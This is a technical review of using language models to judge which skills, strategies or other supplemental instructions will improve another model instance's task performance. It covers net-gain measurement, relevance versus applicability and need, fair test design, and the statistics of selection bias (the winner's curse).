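# Language models as judges of which supplemental instructions will help another instance

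## What the judge is asked, and what would make its answer right

A prompt is all the text a large language model receives before it starts to write. Besides the task itself, a prompt often contains supplemental instructions, which are text that someone has added in the hope that the model will do the task better. They can be a strategy, a checklist, a retrieved passage or a skill, which is a reusable file of procedures, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent can load for a task. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 124,425 skill records from two public marketplaces and kept 37,596 after removing incomplete, little-used, non-English and duplicate ones. One way to choose among so many candidates that takes little compute is to ask a language model which text will help. The model that rates or chooses the text is the judge,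 and the model that then does the task is the target model.

Take a task from SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of real requests from online forums. A user supplies a workbook and wants a new version of its Data sheet, with the formatting of columns D to G intact and plain numbers instead of formulas in the Sum cells. Three passages are on offer:

- The Python passage recommends using the workbook only for reading and writing. The model should calculate every result in Python and put the finished number in the cell, because nothing evaluates a formula when no spreadsheet program is running.
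- The general passage is eight steps of sensible procedure, such as inspecting the file first, settling exactly what the user wants, and reopening the saved file to check it.
- The xlsx skill is Anthropic's published set of instructions for spreadsheet work.

All three passages are real. For *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote the Python passage and the general passage from records of attempts at spreadsheet tasks by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The xlsx skill appears in an experiment in *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One instance of a model reads the task and rates the passages. A second instance gets the task with the top-rated passage in its prompt and edits the workbook.

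An instance here is a model running on a single conversation, regardless of hardware, which is close to the "virtual instance" that *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses. Two instances of one model share their weights, the numbers fixed by training, but not their context, so the judge never sees the second instance's half-finished workbook. When a model "assesses itself" in this setting, it predicts how a copy will behave in a situation that the judge is not in.

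Sharing weights may help less than one would expect. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations of traits such as sycophancy and rule-breaking. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at only +0.24 with what they did. When they were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", their answers matched their own behaviour about as well, at +0.28. Neither figure concerns supplemental instructions. The wider question is also disputed, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier experiments as showing that models model themselves better than they model others.

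### Net gain

The judge's answer is right if it matches the net gain: the target model's score with the instructions minus its score on the same tasks without them. The model must be the same in both cases, and so must the harness, which is the software around a model that manages its context, tools and steps when it works as an agent. In symbols, for instructions *S*, target model *M* and test tasks *Q*,

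Δ = score(*M* with *S*, on *Q*) − score(*M* alone, on *Q*).

If the net gain is below zero, the instructions made the target model worse, which is called negative transfer. Huang and colleagues use this definition for skills, and *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines the usefulness of a retrieved passage by the same subtraction.

GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with no added text on the spreadsheet tasks that Huang and colleagues set aside for testing. The Python passage raised the score by 14.7 points and the general passage raised it by 4.3. A judge choosing between those two for GPT-5.4 should therefore pick the Python passage.

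The words "for GPT-5.4" cannot be dropped. Lan and colleagues gave the xlsx skill, word for word the same, to three OpenAI models in one harness, on the same 200 test tasks:

| Target model | Without the skill | With the skill | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 59.0% | 67.5% | +8.5 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | −8.5 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | +10.0 |

No single rating of the xlsx skill is correct for all three models, because "helpful" is false for gpt-5.4-mini and "harmful" is false for the other two. Net gain depends on both the text and the target model, so a judge that isn't told the target model lacks information it needs to answer.

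Lan and colleagues' explanation is that a strong model fills in steps the skill leaves implicit, mostly inspection and verification, while a weak one skips them. In one attempt at the Data sheet task, gpt-4.1-mini stopped checking once the workbook had recalculated without errors, and did not reopen the file to look at the cells it had changed. The explanation is plausible, but it does not give a judge a simple rule, because the weakest of the three models gained the most.

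The effect of instructions also depends on the harness. When Huang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the effect of GPT-5.4-mini's instructions on GPT-5.4 went from +9.0 points to −5.5. *SkillsBench* (2026), which compared runs with and without skills on 87 tasks, also found that the same model uses skills differently in different harnesses. Cheng and colleagues found tasks on which the same skills help some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. The +14.7 for the Python passage and the +8.5 for the xlsx skill therefore cannot be used to rank the two, because the experiments used different harnesses and test tasks, and GPT-5.4 started from 37.2% in one and 59.0% in the other.

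### Relevance, applicability and need

A judge that cannot observe net gain needs a substitute, and the easiest one is topic. Information retrieval researchers have long distinguished topic from usefulness. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to a 1971 paper by William Cooper, and adds that when the reader is a language model, usefulness can vary from one model to the next. For supplemental instructions, it helps to distinguish three things.

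*Relevance* is whether the instructions are about the same subject or kind of task. *Applicability* is whether the target model can carry them out under this task's conditions. *Need* is whether the target model would fail, or do worse, without them.

Some invented passages show how these can differ. Suppose the target model has Python but no spreadsheet program or telephone, and adds up columns correctly without help. Suppose it fails the Data sheet task only because the totals must leave out refunded orders, which the sheet marks with an unexplained code.

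- "Open the workbook in Excel and press F9 to refresh the totals" is relevant. It is not applicable, because there is no Excel, and the model does not need it, because its additions are already right.
- "Print the Python version before you begin" is applicable. It has nothing to do with spreadsheets, and leaving it out costs nothing.
- "To find out what a refund code means, ring the returns desk", from a shop's customer-service manual, meets a need, since the model fails without that information. But the manual is about customer service, and the model cannot ring anyone.

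None of these would produce a net gain. Relevance still seems useful as a first filter. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) studied question answering with retrieved text and found a small positive correlation between the text's relevance and its benefit to the model. Some highly relevant text led to poor answers, but the study found no evidence that irrelevant text produced large gains.

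Real skills fail in the same ways. One task in Cheng et al. was to clean up laboratory measurements recorded in mixed units. The candidate ranked first for relevance was a medical unit converter, but it works only if the user already knows which unit each number is in, and identifying the units was most of the task. The second-ranked candidate, a guide to cleaning clinical data, left less for the agent to work out because it covered unit standardisation, incomplete rows and implausible values.

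Another task was to schedule exams, and the skills supplied with it favour integer programming, an exact optimisation method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved the task in all three runs without the skills. With them it timed out in all three, and in one of those runs it spent its time debugging the integer program. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills in the same harness, though in one it switched to a simpler method after the recommended solver was cut off. The skills were relevant for both models, but DeepSeek did not need them and could not carry them out in the time allowed.

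Need is the easiest of the three to overlook, because when a model succeeds with the instructions, they appear to have caused the success. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, ran 240 logic and medical-calculation problems with and without a matching skill. The model got 227 right (94.6%) with the skill, but it also got 204 of those right without it. The skill corrected 23 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong, a net gain of 6.7 points. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) separates out tasks where the strongest models already average at least 95% without a skill, and checks whether the skill helps a middle tier of models on those tasks.

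The literature does not use these words consistently. Guo and colleagues write that "relevance is not applicability", but they include need in applicability. The judging prompt in *Skill-V* (2026) defines a skill as applicable if it could be useful at some point in the task, whether or not its preconditions hold yet, which is closer to relevance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) is closer to the sense used here because it requires a skill to be executable in the current state and its preconditions to hold.

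### Which decision, and on what evidence

A judge has to get the order of the net gains right to choose the best candidate, and the sign right to decide whether to add anything at all. If gpt-5.4-mini were the target and the xlsx skill, at −8.5 points, were the least bad of three candidates, a judge that picked it would have ranked the candidates correctly but made the model worse. Guo and colleagues separate the two decisions in their system, where one step proposes a skill and another decides whether to load it or abstain. Abstaining can be right even when the skill would not lower the score. In a second experiment by the same group, the skill that matched the task left correctness unchanged and only added cost on 142 of 199 tasks.

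The judge can also be given two kinds of evidence. In text-only judging, the judge rates instructions by reading them, without any run of the target model. Huang and colleagues give the judge only a one-sentence description of the domain and two skill texts, and ask which will produce better agent performance. In output-based judging, the judge compares what the target model produces under each candidate. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes a tool in which agents compare outputs from two versions of a skill, or outputs with and without a skill, without being told which is which. Each run starts in a clean context.

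Text-only judging takes little compute, but the judge has to guess what the target model will do with the text. Output-based judging replaces the guess with a sample of real behaviour, but it requires running the target model under every candidate. The judge still has to recognise the better result, and it may not. Huang and colleagues note that spreadsheet answers written as formulas can look reasonable yet be unreliable under evaluation, which is the failure the Python passage warns against.

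The judge can rate candidates one at a time or compare two, whatever evidence it is given. With *Skill-V*'s prompt, the judge gives each skill a label (applicable, not applicable or uncertain), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. Separate ratings let the judge reject every candidate, provided the scale means the same thing from one candidate to the next. Huang and colleagues' prompt forces a choice between two candidates, which removes the need for a consistent scale but doesn't show whether either text is better than an empty prompt. A comparison can show this if "no skill" is one of the two options, as Anthropic's tool allows.

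### What a fair test requires

Testing a judge requires measuring the net gains and comparing them with its answers. The tasks used to measure gains must be held out, meaning that nobody used them to write or choose the instructions. Huang and colleagues split their tasks in half, drew the skills from attempts at one half, and measured gains on the other. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark design whose results are still to come, also requires that a skill serve a class of problems and not contain the answer to a particular task or commands that solve it directly. If the judge works from sample outputs, the final score should also exclude the tasks that produced them.

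The test also needs a baseline without the instructions. OpenHands, which develops a coding agent, says teams skip this part most often, and warns that without it success "tells you almost nothing". Ideally the two conditions differ only in the added text. Cheng and colleagues told their agents to consult the skills when skills were present, so their gains reflect the effect of both the text and the request. Dong and colleagues keep the task prompt identical and, in their main condition, start every run with a new session, directory and memory, so that a second attempt cannot use notes from the first.

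The score must not come from the judge. If the judge is biased toward a certain style of workbook and also grades the workbooks, it will tend to choose that style and grade it highly, so the choice will look good whatever the workbook contains. This is circularity, the use of the same model or standard both to choose the instructions and to show that the choice was good. Dong and colleagues avoid it by using fixed programs for all the marking. Each task also needs repeated runs, because agents' results vary. With three runs per task, as in Cheng and colleagues' study, the pass rate on one task can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the exam-scheduling case is more an illustration than a measurement.

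Finally, the judge must be compared with choosing at random. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, five models, including those that wrote the Python passage and the general passage, each wrote spreadsheet instructions for GPT-5.4. The net gains were 4.3, 6.3, 9.0, 14.0 and 14.7 points. Even a judge that picked the worst instructions would beat the no-instructions baseline by 4.3 points. Picking at random would gain 9.7 points on average, so a perfect judge could add only 5.0 more.

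## Systems that choose their own instructions, and what their overall results show

Models were choosing among strategies before anyone packaged skills as files. These early systems differ mainly in what information the model has when it chooses and in how many other steps come between the choice and the final score.

### Choosing among strategies, 2023 and 2024

Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, gave a model 39 short descriptions of ways to reason, which they call modules. One asks how to break the problem into smaller parts, and another is simply "Let's think step by step." The system then works as follows:

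1. **Select.** The model reads all the descriptions and a few examples of the task without answers, and lists the modules it considers useful.
2. **Adapt.** It rewords those modules for the task. For arithmetic, breaking the problem into sub-problems becomes calculating each operation in order.
3. **Implement.** It turns the reworded modules into a plan with blanks to fill in, using a human-written plan for a different task as a pattern.
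4. **Solve.** A new prompt contains the plan and one problem, and the model fills in the blanks.

The planning usually happens once per task, so the same plan serves every problem of that kind.

In meta-reasoning prompting, described in *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the model chooses among seven published prompting methods separately for each problem. It reads a description of each method, taken from the abstract of the paper that introduced it. The model considers how hard the problem is and what mistakes it might make in choosing, rates each method's suitability from 1 to 7, and uses the top one. In a worked example, the problem is to make 24 out of 1, 2, 4 and 7. The model gives 6 to Tree-of-Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and can backtrack, 4 to Self-Refine, which revises a first answer, and 1 to a method for working out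 what characters in a story believe. Its reasons are sensible, but they come entirely from the descriptions, since the model doesn't try any of the methods before rating them.

In *StraGo* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the strategies guide a model that rewrites the task's prompt, rather than the model that does the task. GPT-4 attempts some problems with the current prompt, notes why it succeeded or failed, and writes three strategies for acting on each note. Claude, Anthropic's model, scores every strategy from 0 to 100 on its match with the note, its clarity and its likely effectiveness. The strategy with the best average over five ratings guides the rewrite. Wu and colleagues use a different model as scorer because a model may favour its own writing. The five ratings are not fully independent, because Claude gives them in a single answer as the opinions of five imagined experts, and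 the later ratings can copy the earlier ones.

*StrategyLLM* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an older system, tests strategies instead of rating them. GPT-3.5 writes several strategies, follows each on a few example problems, and keeps those that lead to right answers often enough. It revises the others and tries again. This first test is weak because the model sees each example's answer and is told to reach it. The system then tests the best candidates on 100 further problems, without showing the model the answers, and keeps the strategies that score highest. A judge is supposed to replace this kind of measurement, which requires 100 problems with known answers. A user with one workbook to fix does not have them.

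*Chain of Mindset* (2026) reviews some later systems that choose again in the middle of a problem, since different steps may need different strategies. Agents that use skills can do this too.

### Staged loading of skills

Anthropic introduced its skill format in 2025 and made it an open standard that December, according to the company's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Each skill has a name, a short description, a main file of instructions and sometimes extra files. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, both put the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt and let the agent decide which skills to read in full. This approach is called staged loading, or progressive disclosure.

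| Stage | What the model has read about the skill | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | The name, and a description of at most 1,024 characters | Whether the task matches the description |
| After choosing the skill | The main file of instructions | Whether to follow them, and which extra files to open |
| During the work | Any extra files it opened, and the output of any scripts it ran | Whether to carry on with the skill's method |

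The harness loads the skills. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version tested at the software company Workday, in which the model writes a short command, such as "load_skill" with the skill's name, and the harness adds the skill's main file to the next prompt. Loading in stages saves space. With 50 skills, the model Qwen3-14B used 14,875 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) per task when the harness loaded every skill in full, and 2,719 with staged loading. Descriptions also take up space, so Codex limits them to 2% of the context window. *SkillBrowser* (2026) found that agents load the skill they need less often as the number of descriptions grows.

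Suppose someone packaged the Python passage from the spreadsheet experiment as a skill, with the description "Edits Excel workbooks with Python. Use when the task supplies an .xlsx file." An agent with the Data sheet task could tell from the description that the skill was relevant, but it would have to load the main file to see the advice to write finished numbers instead of formulas, or to check whether it had the tools to follow that advice. The instructions would then be in its context, and although the agent could ignore them, it could no longer do the task as if it had never read them.

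The first decision therefore depends on how well the skill's author describes it. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, contrasts "Handles releases", which gives the model almost nothing to match, with a description that mentions release notes, version tags and changelogs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, warns that an inaccurate or incomplete description can make an agent pick the wrong skill or miss the right one. Even an accurate description only states what the skill is for. The format has an optional compatibility field but does not require the author to report a measured gain for any model.

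### What the judge is asked

Relevance, applicability and need can be separate questions. For the Data sheet task, a rating prompt might read:

> Below are a task, the model that will do it, and instructions that could be added to that model's prompt. Do not do the task yourself.
>
> **Task:** [the user's request and a summary of the workbook]
> **Model and conditions:** GPT-5.4, with Python, no spreadsheet program, 20 minutes
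> **Instructions:** [the full text]
>
> **Relevance.** Are the instructions about this kind of task? Rate from 0 to 10.
> **Applicability.** Check each step in turn. Can this model carry it out under these conditions? Name any step it can't, then rate from 0 to 10.
> **Need.** What would this model probably get wrong without the instructions, and would they prevent that mistake? Rate from 0 to 10.
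> **Decision.** Add the instructions or leave them out? Leave them out if any rating is low.

Separate ratings would not make the judge accurate, but they would make its mistakes easier to trace. A high rating for need is wrong if the model turns out to do the task well alone, for example. None of the systems above asks all three questions:

| System | Relevance | Applicability | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
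| Self-Discover | Asks which modules are "crucial" for the task | Does not ask, but rewords the modules to fit the task | Does not ask |
| Meta-reasoning prompting | Part of one suitability score | Part of the same score | Does not ask |
| StraGo | Asks about match | Partly, by asking about clarity | Does not ask, but has seen where the current prompt fails |
| Staged loading | The agent matches task to description | The agent can check only after loading | Depends on the agent |
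| StrategyLLM | Runs the strategies instead | Runs the strategies instead | Does not ask |

StraGo's question about clarity only roughly measures applicability. Its prompt gives full marks to a strategy that "any teacher" could implement, whether or not GPT-4 could.

The largest gap in these systems is in judging whether the model needs supplemental instructions at all. Self-Discover has the model select "several" modules, and meta-reasoning prompting requires a choice from the list, so neither judge can answer that the target model would do better with nothing added. Staged loading allows that answer, since an agent can leave every skill unopened. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* describes Claude as reading the main file if it "determines a skill is needed". But the agent has to decide that from the skill's description, which doesn't include how the agent performs without the skill.

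Chen and colleagues' router has the same ambiguity. It chooses skills by reading signals from inside the agent's own model. One is how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" when asked whether a skill provides what the task needs. A task can need a correct total even when the model already adds correctly without the skill, so "yes" doesn't mean the model needs the skill.

### Overall gains and their other possible causes

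On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-4 scored 58% when it answered directly and 81% with Self-Discover. Its score rose from 51% to 85% on Thinking for Doing, a test of social reasoning, and from 70.5% to 73% on competition mathematics.

These gains do not show that the model selected the right modules, partly because almost any strategy might have helped. GPT-4 scored 75% on BIG-Bench Hard with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which just tells the model to reason in steps. That fixed instruction, which involved no selection, gave 17 of the 23 points gained. Self-Discover beat chain-of-thought on 14 of the 23 tasks, tied on three and lost on six. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 scored 92% with chain-of-thought but only 70% with Self-Discover. On Thinking for Doing, however, chain-of-thought added only one point, so something else in Self-Discover produced the rest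 of the gain.

The improvement could have come from the adapting and planning. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four tasks with selection alone, then with adaptation added, then with the full plan, and accuracy rose at each stage. This is good evidence that the later steps help, but it is little evidence about selection, because every version used the modules the model had selected and none used random modules or all 39.

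Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, reran the system on newer models, keeping the selection prompt the same and changing only the format of the plan written after selection. On 200 mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-405B scored 63.5% with a structured plan and 75.5% with a plan in ordinary prose. Mistral-Large scored 67.5% and 76.5%. If the plan's format can move the score by 9 to 12 points, a gain of that size for the whole system could occur even with mediocre selection.

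Self-Discover's gain may also come from extra computation, since its prompts and answers are longer than those of plain chain-of-thought. On two tasks, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 produce ten chains of thought per problem and took the most common answer, and Self-Discover still did better. So computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain on those two tasks. They didn't run this comparison on the other tasks.

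In StraGo, later testing can hide Claude's mistakes in choosing strategies. The system raised GPT-4's accuracy on TREC, a question-sorting benchmark, from 71.1% with a human-written prompt to 87.2%, while the best competing method reached 84.9%. Removing the strategies lowered the score to 85.2%, so they added about two points. But Wu and colleagues did not compare Claude's top-rated strategy with one picked at random from the three. The system also tries around 310 prompts in a run and keeps those that score best on a set of validation questions, so if Claude picks a bad strategy, the resulting prompt will probably be discarded.

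StrategyLLM's results have a similar limit. With its best strategy, GPT-3.5 averaged 78.7% on a task of joining the last letters of words, compared with 35.7% when it wrote its own worked examples without a strategy. The gain in mathematics was much smaller, from 34.4% to 35.1%. This comparison shows the value of having a tested strategy, but not how much of that value came from choosing well among the candidates.

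An overall score can also make a good choice look bad. On the mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues checked the plans that PaLM 2-L, a Google model, had made for itself. An expert could have solved the problem by following the plan in 175 of 200 cases, but the model got only 101 right. In 74 cases the plan was sound but the model made a mistake carrying it out, usually in the calculation. A judge that rated those plans highly would have been right that they were sound, but would have overestimated the model's ability to follow them.

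Research on skills has so far had the same difficulty. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) notes that existing studies compare agents that have skills with agents that have none, which measures the skill, the loading and the choice together. Chen and colleagues score the choice separately, and their router beat the strongest competing pipeline by 13.4 points on one benchmark. However, the score depends on whether GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reads the texts and considers the chosen skill at least as suitable as the reference skills. A skill that reads well but lowers the agent's score would therefore still count as a success.

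### A comparison that isolates the judge

To isolate the judge, an experimenter has to change who chooses and keep everything after the choice the same. In Self-Discover, this would mean replacing the selected modules with the same number of random ones, then adapting them, planning and solving as usual. In StraGo, it would mean sometimes using a random one of the three strategies. The judge's contribution is then

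score with the judge's choice − average score with random choices.

Besides the usual baseline without instructions, a run that used the same option on every problem, the one with the best overall results, would show whether the judge was better than a fixed rule.

Meta-reasoning prompting comes closest to this design, because Gao, Xie and colleagues also ran each of the seven methods alone on all seven benchmarks. The average of those seven results is what random choice would score. The paper prints an average of 77.2 for meta-reasoning prompting with GPT-4, but the individual scores it lists average 73.1. Recalculated from the individual scores, the averages out of 100 are:

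| Who or what chooses | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the seven methods | 66.7 | 47.2 |
| The model, by meta-reasoning prompting | 73.1 | 49.2 |
| Best single method for everything | 69.5 | 52.1 |
| Best method for each benchmark | 77.6 | 59.0 |

GPT-4 gained 6.4 points over random choice, a little under 60% of the gain from using the best method for each benchmark. It also beat the best single method. GPT-3.5 gained only two points over random choice and would have done better by using one method, Solo Performance Prompting, on every benchmark. The last two rows of the table use hindsight, since the best methods could be identified only after running them.

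This is the best evidence from the early systems that a model can choose usefully from descriptions, but the choice may have been unusually easy. About two-fifths of GPT-4's lead over random choice came from the puzzle of making 24. That puzzle comes from the paper that introduced Tree-of-Thoughts, and the judge's description of the method came from the paper's abstract. GPT-4 may have recognised the puzzle as one used to demonstrate the method, which would not help it choose between two unfamiliar spreadsheet skills. The experiment also included no run without a method, so it cannot show whether the model needed one.

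A finer test would look at individual problems. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) tested three small models on logic puzzles without a strategy and with each of four strategies. On puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 47.2% without a strategy and between 45.1% and 49.0% with one. Yet at least one strategy led to the right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles, which suggests that always picking a strategy that works could add more than 30 points.

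Much of that may be luck. Phi-4's answers vary from run to run, so four attempts with the same strategy would also together solve more puzzles than one. If every puzzle were equally hard and the four attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time, even if no strategy suited any puzzle better than another. Phi-4 also did not always use the strategy it was given. In a sample of 100 answers per strategy, it followed one strategy 99% of the time and another only 55%. To measure how much a perfect judge could add, an experimenter would have to run each strategy several times on every puzzle, use some of the runs to pick the best strategy for that puzzle, and score it on the rest.

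## How accurate a judge must be for its choices to pay

How much a judge adds to the target model's score depends on how many candidates it chooses from, how much the candidates' net gains differ, and how closely its ratings follow those gains.

### The expected gain of the best-rated candidate

Suppose the candidates' net gains have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, which measures how far a typical candidate is from the mean. Let *r* be the correlation between the judge's ratings and the net gains. It is 1 if the ratings follow the gains exactly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the judge tends to prefer worse instructions. The expected gain of the judge's choice then follows in three steps:

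1. Subtract the average rating from each rating and divide by the ratings' standard deviation, so that a rating of +1 is one standard deviation above average.
2. If the ratings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the highest of *K* ratings is on average *e*(*K*), the expected maximum of *K* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20.
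3. If ratings and gains are jointly normal, a candidate with rating *z* has an expected net gain of *m* + *r*·*s*·*z*. For the best-rated candidate, *z* is on average *e*(*K*).

Expected net gain of the best-rated candidate = *m* + *r* · *s* · *e*(*K*)

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives an equivalent expression for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small set of tasks. The paper connects this expression to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a herd improves when a farmer breeds from the best animals.

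With *m* = 2 points, *s* = 3 points and five candidates, random choice gains 2.0 points on average, and a perfect judge gains 2 + 3 × 1.16, or about 5.5. About a quarter of candidates drawn from that distribution do harm. These values are realistic, since Huang and colleagues tested five skills for each of 30 combinations of target model and domain and found similar ones. The gains average 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9 within a combination, and 25% are negative.

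The formula is only approximate for real candidates. In Huang and colleagues' data, the best of the five skills gained 5.0 points on average, but the formula gives 5.7. The difference arises partly because the spread varies a lot between combinations. Gains can also have a long lower tail. Hu and Tang found that a few rewrites were catastrophic, and that the normal model then overstated how reliable the measured scores were.

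### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

Most tests of judges report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation. To convert one to the other, start with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is therefore twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows. For jointly normal data, tau is also (2/π) · arcsin(*r*), a formula given in *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025). Setting the two equal gives

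pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. Huang and colleagues measured 46.4% for a judge without criteria and 73.8% for the same judge with a tested set of criteria, which correspond to correlations of about −0.11 and 0.68. In the example with five candidates:

| Pairwise accuracy | *r* | Expected net gain of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4% | −0.11 | 1.6 |
| 50% (random choice) | 0 | 2.0 |
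| 60% | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 73.8% | 0.68 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 5.5 |

Improvements near 50% are worth the most. Going from 50% to 60% adds 1.1 points, while going from 90% to 100% adds only 0.2.

Even the judge at 46.4% does better than an empty prompt here, because the candidates help on average. If they lowered scores by 2 points on average, with the same spread, a judge would need a correlation above 0.57, or a pairwise accuracy above 69%, for its top choice to have a positive expected gain. Such candidates are common in some settings. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions repeatedly, the rewrites after the first round lowered scores by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting.

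The conversion assumes that the test included every pair, but researchers often leave out near-ties because measurement noise makes their true order uncertain. Leaving them out raises the judge's measured accuracy, since the remaining pairs are easier to order. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012) gives a formula for how the chance of ordering two items correctly depends on the gap between them. By this formula, a judge with *r* = 0.68 in the example would be right about 59% of the time for candidates one point apart and 86% for candidates five points apart. On a test that kept only gaps of at least five points, it would score about 93%.

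Huang and colleagues excluded pairs with gaps of 0.5 points or less, and the same rule would remove about 9% of the pairs in the example. Adjusting for this lowers the correlation implied by their 73.8% accuracy from 0.68 to about 0.63, and the expected gain from 4.4 to 4.2. Noise in the measured gains has the opposite effect, because it makes a good judge look less accurate than it is.

### Why the winner's rating is too high

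Suppose the judge states its ratings as predicted net gains in points, and each prediction is the true gain plus a random error that averages zero. For a correlation of 0.68 in the example, the errors have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The judge is not optimistic overall, but the prediction for its top choice is still too high on average:

| Number of candidates | Average prediction for the winner | Average true gain of the winner |
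|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 13.1 | 7.1 |

The candidate with the highest rating usually got it partly because it is good and partly because the judge's error favoured it. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the curse, three options are each worth zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

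Searching over more candidates increases the overstatement, because a large lucky error becomes more likely. In the table, the overstatement grows from nearly 3 points with five candidates to nearly 6 with 100. The true gain still rises, but only because the table's errors are random and normally distributed. If the judge consistently overrates some kind of text, a longer search is more likely to find an extreme case of it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reviews evidence of this from best-of-n search, in which a system generates many answers and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. As the number of answers grows, the score keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls.

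Scores from real runs have the same problem when the set of tasks is small. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps those that score best on a validation set. With 16 validation tasks, the reported improvement on Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions, was 18.8 points, but the improvement on 600 other tasks was 1.2 points. When GEPA started from a prompt that was already good, the reported gains on two benchmarks were 25.0 points each, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

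Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward the average before using it. If the ratings are predicted gains with random errors, the corrected estimate is

*m* + *r*² · (rating − *m*).

With five candidates, this correction lowers the winner's average prediction from 7.1 to 2 + 0.46 × 5.1, or about 4.4, which is its true average gain. The correction doesn't change which candidate ranks first, and it requires estimates of *m* and *r* from measured gains.

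### What averaging several ratings can fix

A judge can rate the same text differently each time. Averaging several ratings reduces that random error but does not remove a bias that all the ratings share. If a judge gives tidy checklists high ratings whether or not they help, averaging ten of its ratings will not correct that bias.

Running a judge twice gives an estimate of how much averaging its repeated ratings could help. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) did this with a judge that scored 17 pieces of work, such as web pages, made by AI agents. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83 with each other, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the median of three human raters. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, nine ratings would raise the 0.71 to about 0.77, and no number of ratings could raise it above 0.78. These figures are rough because there were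 only 17 items. Huang and colleagues' judge without criteria did no better than guessing even with nine votes on each pair.

Using several different models as judges can help more than using one, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Testing the chosen instruction on new tasks doesn't remove a judge's bias if the same judge grades the results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a related mathematical example in which a model is accurate on average and the analyst checks the choice on separate data, yet the chosen option is worth nothing because the model is wrong about exactly the option that looks best.

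### Whether to add anything at all

If a judge rates every candidate instruction 3 points too high, its ranking and therefore its pairwise accuracy are unaffected, but it will predict a gain for instructions that lower the target model's score by 2 points.

A judge's scale may also have no point that means "no effect". In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), predictions based on models' ratings of counselling sessions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with experts' ratings on a five-point scale. But sessions that the experts rated 2 got an average prediction of 3.28, and sessions they rated 5 got 3.94. The predictions are useful for ranking sessions, but a cut-off taken from the experts' scale, such as 3, would not work because even the sessions rated 2 have an average prediction above it.

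When the ratings are predicted gains in points, the corrected estimate provides a rule, which is to add the instructions if *m* + *r*² · (rating − *m*) is above zero. With *r* = 0.68 and *s* = 3, the lowest acceptable rating depends on the average candidate:

- If candidates gain 2 points on average, add any with a rating above −2.3. A prediction of slight harm is probably too pessimistic when most candidates help.
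- If candidates lose 2 points on average, add only those with a rating above +2.3.

When the judge rates candidates from 0 to 10, someone has to measure the net gains of a few of them to find the rating at which the gain crosses zero. The alternative is to include the empty prompt as a candidate.

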